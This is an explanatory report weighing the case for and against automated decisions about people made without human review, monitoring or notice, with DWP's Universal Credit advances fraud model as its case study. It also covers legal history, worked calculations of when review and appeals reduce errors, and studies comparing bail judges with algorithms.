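# Automated decisions about people without human oversight, monitoring or notice: the case for and against

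## What it means for a machine to decide about a person

Automated decision-making is the use of software to settle questions about individuals, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, whether a candidate reaches the interview stage or how much benefit a family receives. The software can be as simple as a list of rules. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, credits the practice with faster and more consistent decisions, and with letting small organisations handle large caseloads, in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026). It also warns that one error can quickly affect many people, that those people often cannot see how the software assessed them, and that a pattern which holds for a group may be wrong for a given member.

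An automated decision is one that software makes about a person and puts into effect without a human judging that case. A decision is consequential if it materially affects a person's income, work, housing, credit, education, health care, benefits or liberty. Many automated decisions are not consequential. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives an example that is not, a video service picking a viewer's next film, and one that is, a bank's software freezing an account on suspicion of fraud. The deployer of a system is the organisation that uses it to make decisions, and the developer is whoever built it.

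### One request for a benefit advance

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the 2024–25 financial year. It uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud among the requests. DWP's public record *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025) gives enough detail to follow one request through.

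The decision starts with the details a claimant enters in a claim, which the Universal Credit system passes to the model in real time. DWP used to require every claimant to attend an appointment where staff verified these details before paying an advance. A person who checks the details at this stage can catch an error before the software infers anything from it.

The model uses the data to give each new request a score, which is an estimated probability of fraud. DWP trained it on the outcomes of past requests. People shape the calculation beforehand, when they choose the training data and the characteristics that the model may use. They cannot usefully intervene while it runs in real time.

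A probability has no effect until someone sets a threshold score above which a request counts as high risk. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* explains that DWP staff review the claimants who score above it. A lower threshold catches more fraud but delays more honest people. Officials can settle that trade-off in advance for everyone, and the caseworker handling a single request does not reconsider it.

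The next step, the action, depends on the request's risk. A high-risk request goes to a DWP employee, who looks at all the available information and approves or declines it. The payment stays on hold in the meantime, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit*. When the employee approves a request, the median delay is one day longer than for requests that DWP describes as "approved automatically". Refusals are rare. DWP told a parliamentary committee that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which directly saved less than £5 million.

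DWP maintains that the model involves no automated decision-making, because a human makes every payment decision. That description fits the refusals but fits the automatic approvals less well. An approval that no employee has judged is also an automated decision under the definition above, and the ICO's draft guidance counts both approving and refusing a benefit as decisions with legal effect. Recipients have little reason to complain about a mistaken approval, so these errors come to light only if the deployer looks for them.

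A claimant who gets a refusal can use the ordinary appeal process or simply ask again. DWP has no separate process for requests that the model picked out. Either way, the official judges the case after the decision has taken effect. The ICO calls this human intervention in *What are the ADM safeguards?*, as distinct from human involvement, which happens while the decision is still open. The weakness of appeal here is that claimants who do not know a model singled out their request cannot make that a ground of complaint.

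### People in the loop and people on it

A system has a human in the loop if no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. The decision goes through only if the human is on the loop. Software that waits for an official's approval therefore differs in kind from software that gives the official a limited time to veto, although the two may look almost the same on a screen.

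A DWP employee is a gate for every request that goes to staff, which includes the high-risk requests and a randomly chosen control group, but nobody is a gate for the requests that DWP approves automatically. Analysts who study the model's results and retrain it are on the loop only in a slow sense, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous, because their corrections help future claimants but come too late for the one whose case revealed the problem. Officials who set limits before a system runs and revise them in light of its results exercise what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control.

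Human review offers little protection if the reviewer approves everything. For review to be meaningful, the reviewer must understand the output, look at other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. The ICO's draft sets similar conditions for every decision, so occasional spot checks do not qualify, and neither does having designed the system. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer on the loop may protect people better than a clerk in the loop who clicks "approve" on each file. Their argument is conceptual, and experiments are needed to find out how often it holds.

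Human oversight depends heavily on vigilance, a person's sustained attention to a system that is usually right. Baum and Laux draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argues that automation often leaves people with a harder task and less practice at it. A related danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. DWP tries to avoid this bias by hiding the model from its employees. The employee sees no risk score, is not told that the request came from the model, and receives control-group requests mixed in with the high-risk ones. This lets the employee judge the claimant independently, but someone who does not know about the model cannot understand its output or notice that it has begun to pick out the wrong people.

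### Monitoring, notice and consent

Such a change is detected through monitoring, the continuing measurement of a deployed system's errors and effects. A caseworker with one file cannot tell whether the model refers some group too often, but DWP can because its staff review a random sample of requests as well as the high-risk ones. On that comparison, the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

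DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), a fairness assessment, compares how often the model referred members of a group with how often staff then refused them. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff refused referred people from both groups at equivalent rates. The model also referred some age groups more often, and those referrals were less often correct. DWP judged it reasonable to keep the model running and promised to retrain it.

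These measurements have limits. DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few high-risk claimants had answered its optional equality questions. A referral also counted as correct whenever an employee refused the payment, so an error made by both the model and staff would have counted as a success. Monitoring also has to continue because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it is used on. Fraudsters can cause such a shift just by changing their methods.

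The public sees little of this. DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the number of requests it scores. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts that number at almost a million in a year and reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. IMA (2026), the public body that protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, reports that information shared by DWP assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Outsiders cannot check this. A system can thus be closely monitored and still secret. It can also be disclosed but unmonitored, as when an employer states on its application form that software ranks the candidates but never counts how many good ones the software turns away.

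Notice means telling people that an organisation uses a system to decide about them, either before it is used or after a decision. DWP gives general notice in a privacy policy, which mentions that it may use artificial intelligence to process claimants' data. A claimant who reads it learns that scoring may happen, but nothing about what happened to a particular request. Consent means agreeing to an automated decision when refusal is a real option. Somebody who needs an advance to pay the bills hardly has that option, and DWP describes no way to opt out of the scoring.

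These safeguards cannot replace one another. Review can correct an error in one claimant's case that would barely change the monitoring statistics. A claimant who receives notice may contest a refusal without learning how often the system is wrong.

### Rules, scores, language models and agents

An overseer's job depends on the kind of software. A fixed rule applies one test to everyone, and anyone with its text can check a result by hand. The ICO's draft does not treat applying a simple rule as a decision by the system. Its example is a business that accepts some payment cards and rejects others, where a human made the decision in advance. This report uses a wider definition of an automated decision that includes rules, because a rule that misstates the law can cut off a benefit just as a bad prediction can. Overseers of rules mostly need to read them, test them and consider cases their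 drafters did not foresee.

Statistical scores are harder to inspect. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes another DWP tool, which searches some two million messages a month from Universal Credit claimants for words and phrases that may signal a risk of harm. It multiplies the matches by weights and flags the message as urgent if the result passes a chosen threshold. Each step is simple, but to check whether the weights are right, someone has to count missed emergencies and false alarms across many messages, including those the tool didn't flag.

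Language models, which generate text in response to text, can handle letters and medical notes that don't fit a standard form. Small changes in wording may alter their output, and the reasons they give may not match the process that produced the answer. They also affect how independently a person can review a case. Baum and Laux distinguish reviewers who form their own judgement from those whose judgement depends on the system's representation of the case. A caseworker who reads only a model's summary of a file is close to the second kind, because nothing the summary omits can affect the decision. Meaningful review then requires the original documents and the time to read them.

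Agents are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, such as looking up a customer, updating a record or sending an email. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Because an agent may do all four with no natural pause for approval, they want controls on what a system may do at the moment it acts, as well as on what data it may read. Baum and Laux likewise suspect that monitoring and later correction may not be enough at the speed and scale at which agents work, and see more promise in limits people set beforehand.

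The ICO is still collecting evidence on AI agents, and the themes of its inquiry include security, logging and who counts as legally responsible (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). An ICO director has already said that an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

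Agents also increase the likelihood of chained decisions, in which one system's output becomes another's input, often across organisations. Systems that are not linked in this way can still make correlated errors if they share data, models or suppliers, and those errors affect the same people each time.

### The first laws

Legislators took up these questions long before machine learning was common. The French data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and companies from basing a decision solely on one. It also gave people the right to know and dispute the reasoning behind automated processing when its results were used against them.

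US law first addressed the subject in consumer credit. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refused an applicant because of a credit report had to tell the applicant so and name the agency that supplied the report. The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gave rejected applicants a right to the specific reasons. Lenders must provide these adverse-action notices whether a clerk or a computer refused the loan. The notice rules allow a computer to make the decision, but they give the applicant information to dispute.

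Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive spread the French approach across the Union. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or other significant effects and were based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for instance, their creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The word "solely", which survives in current EU and UK law, has caused trouble ever since because it gives deployers a reason to add a token human signature.

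### How common automated decisions are

*Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), from the US digital-rights group EFF, lists landlords, employers, courts, public agencies, insurers and police among the users of automated decisions but gives no figures. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) collects some for Britain. In a government survey for 2024, 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making. In finance, 75% of firms used AI, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions, though only 2% of those were fully autonomous. Central government's public register listed more than 100 algorithmic tools by November 2025, for purposes such as fraud detection, tax investigation and child maintenance. The register includes tools that only influence decisions, so its total is not a count of automated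 decisions.

These numbers are uncertain, because the finance figures vary widely with the definition used and the 1% depends on how businesses classify their own systems. The ICO suggests that the 1% is low because many systems keep some human involvement, but its own work on hiring gives reason to doubt this. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many had described their tools as decision support when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. The employers were volunteers and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't be used to estimate a national rate, but the 1% is probably an undercount.

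Official answers need equally careful reading. In October 2026, DWP told a member of Parliament that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Ten months earlier, it had published the record of a model that refers advance requests to staff because they look fraudulent. Both statements can be true if a staff review is not an "investigation". IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that by November the department was testing AI to select Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions.

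### What different kinds of evidence can answer

To judge whether unsupervised, unmonitored or unannounced decisions do more good than harm, researchers must answer several questions that need different kinds of evidence. They can use argument and calculation to establish what a safeguard would be worth under given error rates and costs. They compare human and machine decisions on the same cases to learn which makes fewer mistakes, and run experiments with known machine mistakes to learn whether reviewers catch them. Court rulings and official inquiries show how a particular system went wrong, but not how common such failures are. Measurements of systems in use can show whether they stay accurate when conditions change, and studies of linked systems can show whether an error about a person passes from one organisation to another. Legal texts set out what deployers owe to the people they decide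 about. Researchers need data on notices, opt-outs and appeals to find out whether those people use their rights and how often an appeal overturns a wrong decision.

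## Arguments for and against, and how to calculate the effect of a safeguard

Whether an automated decision looks good or bad depends on the alternative. Most software is crude compared with a careful official who reads the whole file and hears the applicant out, but few applicants get such an official. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, argue that governments already run on algorithms, because the human brain and the procedures groups of officials use to reach decisions both work like algorithms. They consider these human algorithms arguably more complex than digital ones and more open to abuse.

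Coglianese and Lai want officials to ask whether each proposed task meets the basic conditions for machine learning to succeed, and whether software would demonstrably improve on the present arrangement. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) describes the conditions for machine learning more exactly in *A Right to a Human Decision*. He writes that it suits high-volume decisions with enough past data to support good predictions, such as welfare eligibility, hiring and bail, but not questions about causes or decisions with an ethical component, which make up much of what courts do.

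### The case for letting software decide

Software treats like cases alike. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms can avoid both bias and noise, according to Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025). Noise is inconsistency, as when a judge applies the same rule differently before and after lunch. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) reports that some of the officials who rule on US disability claims grant benefits 10% of the time and others 90%. Huq notes that federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled.

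Consistency is less valuable than it seems, though, if the software applies a rule incorrectly, because it then repeats the error for everyone.

The argument from speed is stronger, because people waiting for a decision are already being harmed. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes what American claimants face without automation. States paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the Covid-19 pandemic, but fewer than 60% once applications surged. Tens of thousands of veterans have died while waiting for their applications for care to be approved. In 2022, nearly half of all refusals of food assistance were either wrong or lacked proper notice. That last figure is not a human error rate, because it combines wrong decisions with faulty notices, but it is still a poor result.

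*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) reports that Nevada's unemployment agency planned a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling on each appeal. The agency hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes per ruling, or from 3,000 hours to about 83 for every 1,000 rulings. A human referee would still sign each ruling, so the plan would save time mainly by giving the referee less time on each case. How well anyone can review a contested case in five minutes is an open question.

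Huq observes that machine decisions make it cheaper for the state to use its powers, so it uses them more. Advocates of lower cost tend to overlook this drawback. Suppose an agency investigates 10,000 people a year by hand and wrongly accuses 5% of them, which is 500 people. If software lets it check a million people and wrongly accuse only 1%, it wrongly accuses 10,000 people, twenty times as many, even though each check is more accurate.

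Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the comparison with poor human decisions altogether, calling it the "Awful Human Argument". They consider both this and the "Better Together Argument", the claim that machines improve human judgement, far too optimistic about decisions that concern people. Their criticism is fair when someone infers from officials' poor decisions that software is good. It has less force against Coglianese and Lai, who ask for a demonstrated improvement in each use.

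### Mathews v. Eldridge and process that fits the risk

American courts weigh a safeguard against the burden it imposes using a standard test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 he told the state agency that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively found his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and invited more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough. When his payments stopped, he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before they ended. The Court had given welfare recipients that right six years earlier in *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

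The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces the opinion, which sets out three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require.

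The Court ruled against Eldridge on all three factors. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so it expected a wrongful cut-off to do less harm than the loss of welfare. It admitted, however, that a final decision after a hearing took over a year. Medical reports settled most cases, so the Court thought an oral hearing would add little accuracy. It also warned that the money for hearings might come from funds for deserving claimants.

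The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rates they cited ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% among reconsidered decisions that people appealed. Both can be correct, since people who appeal are a small and unusual group. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal.

Both sides of the debate can cite this judgment. The Court assessed the risk of error across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", which supports judging an automated system by its total errors. But it let the agency skip the hearing because Eldridge had already received reasons, access to his file and a chance to reply in writing. Someone refused by software without explanation has had none of these. The constitutional rule binds only government, but a bank or an employer could ask the same three questions.

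Martin and colleagues apply the case to AI, objecting to rules that attach one fixed bundle of safeguards, such as public consultation and a right to opt out, to every use of AI in a sensitive field. Uses within one benefits office vary too much for that. Software may read scanned forms, translate documents, group similar claims, flag suspected fraud or decide a claim by itself. If claimants could opt out of a program that only checks forms for blank answers, the office would have to run a second system for them, and everyone might wait longer. Martin and colleagues want more autonomous systems to receive more scrutiny. They also recommend a "human alongside the loop", meaning people regularly check a random sample of the system's outputs, much as DWP staff do with their control group.

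However, a tool's autonomy is an imperfect guide to its risk. Martin and colleagues place tools that summarise documents near the harmless end of their range, but such a tool can determine the outcome of a claim if the caseworker reads only the summary.

### Objections that greater accuracy would meet

A caseworker who misunderstands a rule gets it wrong for one caseload, while software repeats the mistake in every case it handles. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, whom Engstrom quotes, conclude that automation exchanges the possibility of human bias for "the guarantee of systemic bias". Engstrom answers that human bias is pervasive too, and that a central system is "perfectible at scale", since one correction improves every later decision. Thousands of caseworkers can't be corrected with a single change.

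That answer holds only if the deployer notices the fault and can repair it. Engstrom gives reasons to doubt that many can. Several of the best-known failures involved simple if-then rules, and Engstrom worries most about the thousands of small government offices that buy or build poor tools and lack the skill to oversee them. One repair may also not be enough when several organisations make correlated errors.

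Errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Huq considers this a serious wrong when the pattern follows race or gender, but doesn't think it would be solved by returning decisions to people who make more mistakes, possibly with the same skew. Greater accuracy reduces the number of errors but doesn't settle how the remaining ones should be distributed. When predictions are imperfect and groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, so someone has to choose which to equalize.

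A person may have information that the system lacks. Huq describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the error came to light only because one person took the trouble to investigate. A right to human review seems the obvious remedy.

Huq thinks human review would often make matters worse. Reviewers introduce new errors. The system will have correctly refused some of the people who ask for review, and wealth or education may predict who asks more accurately than the merit of their case does. The law often fixes in advance which facts count, so new reasons add nothing. And if the data omit something important, the deployer should improve the data for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time. Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated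 machine decision", which requires at a minimum that the system does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards.

The point about fixed lists of facts does not settle Taylor's case, because her problem was a wrong fact on the list rather than a novel reason that the list left out. Individual and general remedies are also compatible. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a personal right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of the system as a whole. The general repair that Huq prefers can depend on individual challenges, because a deployer may learn that its records are bad only when somebody complains.

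### Objections that greater accuracy would not meet

In her 2008 article "Technological Due Process", Citron asks who makes the rules. American law generally lets the public comment when an agency makes a general rule, and gives a person a hearing when the agency applies the rule to them. A programmer who translates a policy into code may alter the policy, and neither protection covers that change. The lack of protection would be objectionable even if the altered rule worked well.

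Agencies can partly meet the objection by publishing the decision rule for comment before they use it. Engstrom recounts that the Social Security Administration once did this with a grid for deciding disability claims. The approach works for a grid that people can read, but the public could hardly comment on the thousands of numerical weights in a statistical model. They could still comment on the model's purpose, the permitted data and the acceptable error rates.

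Another complaint is that software gives no reasons, so someone who receives only a score cannot tell whether to dispute a fact, a rule or a calculation. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Huq also argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose the model's purpose and data. This is true, but it does little to help a refused applicant, who needs to know what counted against her. The reasons for a model's design explain only why it scores people as it does in general.

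Nevada's plan shows how a human signature can conceal a lack of human oversight. The software would write the analysis, and a referee who agreed with its recommendation would sign and issue the decision. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing would therefore take less work than disagreeing, and the claimant might receive reasons that no person thought of.

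The objection from dignity is harder to state precisely. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) argue that calculation alone cannot capture a person's dignity, and that some high-stakes automation should be prohibited even where people have nominally consented. Huq doubts that human deciders show more respect. In a busy welfare office, an applicant has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who may judge her in minutes and may simply dislike her, while a machine does not show her contempt. Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, but they chose to use it, and a benefit claimant has no such choice.

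Surveys of people's preferences cannot settle what dignity requires. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a tendency to prefer human deciders even though algorithms generally do better, and *A Right to a Better Decision*, in The Regulatory Review, suggests that this preference may fade. If dignity means that someone must be answerable to the person affected, it matters little whether that person is more comfortable with an automated decision. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the right to a human decision in EU data protection law has secured neither accuracy nor dignity. In its place, the paper proposes protecting human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop, which includes giving them ways to contest decisions.

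Some people object to being judged by statistics about what others have done. Huq finds this unconvincing as a general complaint, because human judgement also relies on generalisations and software can use evidence about the individual. The objection is stronger when the decision assigns blame. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that figure would believe the screen was blue whatever its colour, while someone who looks at it has evidence that depends on its colour at that moment. A fraud score built from traits that a claimant shares with past fraudsters is like the 90% figure, because it would be just as high if this claimant were honest. Penalties based on such a score do not reward honesty, so they deter nobody. Huq notes that most government uses of machine learning predict events and do not assign blame. Even so, the distinction matters in practice,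 because a score can justify checking a claim without justifying a finding of fraud.

Finally, responsibility may fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A clerk who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day is in this position, and the clerk's signature shields the managers who chose the system and set the quota. Better software would fail less often, but the clerk could still be blamed when it did. The best reply is to hold the deployer responsible and either give the reviewer enough time and authority to review properly or stop requiring the signature. Elish's argument therefore counts against token review at least as much as against automation.

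### When human review reduces errors

Reviewers can correct a machine's mistakes and can also spoil its correct decisions. Three rates determine which effect is larger. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *q* the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the machine errors that the reviewer missed remain, and the reviewer's own errors join them:

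errors after review = *e*(1 − *q*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Without review the error rate is simply *e*. Subtracting one from the other shows that review reduces errors only if

*qe* > *f*(1 − *e*)

Human review can add more errors than it removes. In an invented example, a machine decides 100,000 cases and gets 4% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches 40% of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 1,600 of the machine's 4,000 errors, leaving 2,400, but adds 1,920 by overturning 2% of the 96,000 correct decisions. The total rises from 4,000 to 4,320. At five minutes a case, the deployer would pay for about 8,300 hours of review.

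If correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, a reviewer who overturns 40% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the correct ones adds more errors than they remove. To reduce errors overall, the reviewer would have to be more than 24 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one, and this reviewer is only 20 times as likely. To break even, they would have to catch 48% of the mistakes or wrongly overturn no more than about 1.7% of the correct decisions.

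The same reviewer can be valuable beside a poor machine and harmful beside a good one:

| Machine error rate | Errors without review | Machine errors left after review | Errors the reviewer adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 600 | 1,980 | 2,580 |
| 4% | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,920 | 4,320 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 7,800 |

With these values of *q* and *f*, review helps only when the machine is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. If a deployer improves its software without changing the review process, review that used to help may therefore start to do more harm than good.

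A reviewer who ignores the machine reduces errors only by being more accurate than it is. Suppose the reviewer decides every case afresh, imposes the result and is wrong in a share *r* of cases, whatever the machine said. Then *q* is 1 − *r*, *f* is *r*, and the formula reduces to *r*, so the machine's work makes no difference. To make fewer errors than either would alone, the reviewer has to know when to defer to the machine.

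Deployers can reduce total errors by changing which cases people review. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 cases are unusually difficult and contain 2,000 of the 4,000 errors. If the same reviewer sees only these, they correct 800 errors and introduce 160, leaving 3,360 overall. This is a better result than reviewing every case, for a tenth of the work. However, it requires a way to identify difficult cases, and a system can assign high confidence to a wrong decision. Another option is to overturn a decision only when two reviewers independently agree that it is wrong. Together they would catch 16% of the errors and wrongly overturn just 0.04% of the correct decisions, leaving about 3,400 errors. Real colleagues share training and habits, so the actual gain would be smaller.

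All these rates are invented, though controlled experiments have measured how many machine errors reviewers catch. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate, so *f* can matter in practice. The rates affect one another. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may raise both *q* and *f*, and a deployer that counts on its reviewers may accept a higher *e*. The calculation also works only if each decision has a right answer that someone could discover, which may not be true of a judgement such as whether a parent is fit.

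### What notice and appeal can correct

Notice corrects an error only if a chain of other things happens. Let *n* be the share of wronged people whom the deployer tells about the decision, *a* the share of those who appeal and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. Then

errors left = *e*(1 − *nas*)

We assume for now that each of the 4,000 errors wrongs somebody. If the deployer tells 80% of the victims, 3,200 people know. If 10% of them appeal, that is 320 appeals. If 70% of the appeals succeed, the process corrects 224 errors and leaves 3,776. The 70% success rate does not by itself prove that the remedy is effective or that the system is terrible. The figures in *Mathews v. Eldridge* could also be misread as such proof.

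Because the three shares multiply, the smallest one deserves the most attention. Considered separately, telling every victim would raise the number of corrections from 224 to 280, deciding all victims' appeals correctly would raise it to 320, and an appeal from half of those who know would raise it to 1,120. A deployer with these rates would achieve more with a simple appeal form than with a longer privacy notice or a more expert tribunal. Appeal rates vary in practice, and evidence on them comes from programmes in use.

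If *n* is zero, no other factor makes a difference. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a complaint that employers had used Facebook's tools to show certain job advertisements only to men. Lawyers struggled to find women who could bring the case, because people do not know which advertisements they have not seen.

The formula overstates the benefit of appeals in two ways. First, nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour. If half of the 4,000 errors are benefits granted to people who do not qualify, appeals can reach only the other 2,000 and will correct 112. Second, some people whom the machine correctly refused will also appeal and win. If it correctly refused 20,000 people, 80% receive notice, 5% of those appeal and 15% of the appeals succeed, appeals will create 120 new errors, slightly more than the 112 they correct.

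It also undervalues appeals, because a successful appeal can do more than correct one case. If appeals reveal that a single faulty record format caused a quarter of the errors, fixing it can prevent 1,000 mistakes in the next 100,000 cases. Random checks could reveal the same fault without waiting for victims to complain. Either way, the deployer has to repair the system to prevent those mistakes, and compensating people who win their appeals is not enough.

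### When some errors do more harm than others

So far every error has counted equally, which is rarely right. Let *c* be the average harm of an error that the reviewer corrects and *d* the average harm of one that the reviewer adds. Review then reduces total harm if

*qec* > *f*(1 − *e*)*d*

In the worked example, the reviewer corrects 1,600 errors and adds 1,920, so the total goes up. Review is still worthwhile if the corrected errors are on average more than 1.2 times as harmful as the new ones.

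Suppose the software decides on emergency benefits, and a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The 4,000 errors comprise 2,000 of each, so the total harm is 12,000 units. The reviewer catches 40% of each kind but also makes 1,920 new mistakes, and the total harm now depends on how many of those are wrongful refusals. A lenient reviewer might add 320 wrongful refusals and 1,600 wrongful payments, reducing the harm to 10,400. A suspicious reviewer might add 1,600 wrongful refusals and 320 wrongful payments, raising it to 15,520. Both reviewers end with 4,320 errors, so an audit that counted only errors would not show the difference in harm.

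How much weight to give each kind of error is a moral and political choice, and people who favour review sometimes give one kind no weight. Huq insists that leniency also has victims, because a defendant rightly classified as dangerous may commit a violent crime if released, and money paid to someone who does not qualify is unavailable to someone who does. Katyal points out that an algorithm's mistake can be ruinous for people with little money, who can lose work, housing, credit or insurance as a result. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction when it required a hearing before welfare recipients' benefits were cut off but refused one to Eldridge.

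Weights also change the estimated benefit of appeals. Suppose that half of the 4,000 wronged people are poor, and that an error harms them five times as much as it harms the others. Suppose also that, among those who receive notice, 5% of the poor and 15% of the others appeal. The overall appeal rate is still 10%, and the process still corrects 224 errors, but 168 of those corrections go to the others and 56 to the poor. Appeals then correct 5.6% of the errors but remove only 3.7% of the harm.

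## Studies comparing human decisions with machine decisions

To judge whether software should replace an official, researchers need to know how often each would be wrong about the same people. The most careful comparisons come from US bail hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes free until trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) chose bail as a test case because judges make millions of these decisions a year, and each depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

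### The selective-labels problem

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether that person, if released, would have failed to appear in court or committed a new crime. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because the decision determines which cases get a recorded outcome, or label. Lenders likewise never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and employers never learn how well the candidates they rejected would have done the job.

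Comparisons of judges and algorithms can mislead when researchers assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charges and record. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, a judge sees things that the data omit, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Suppose two men have identical files, but the judge releases one and jails the other for threatening a witness during the hearing. An algorithm that uses only the files would release both. Researchers who assume that the second man would have behaved as well as the first will underestimate the harm of releasing him and overrate the algorithm.

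Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem of not knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In the courts they studied, cases went to judges at random, and some judges released more people than others. In an invented example, two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 miss court or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 do. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and would jail the 100 riskiest, 50 of whom are among the 135. That would leave 800 people free and 85 failures, compared with the strict judge's 112 at the same release rate. The researchers don't have to guess anyone's behaviour, because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm ranked.

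This method can show what would happen if an algorithm made a lenient judge stricter, but not what would happen if it released people whom even the most lenient judges jail. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under various assumptions about information the judges had that was missing from the data.

### Judges compared with an algorithm

The algorithm builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones' errors. In the simulations, it could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve these gains and reduce racial disparities at the same time.

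Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a pattern in the judges' mistakes. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. Even a model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It had learned their general approach without the variation from case to case.

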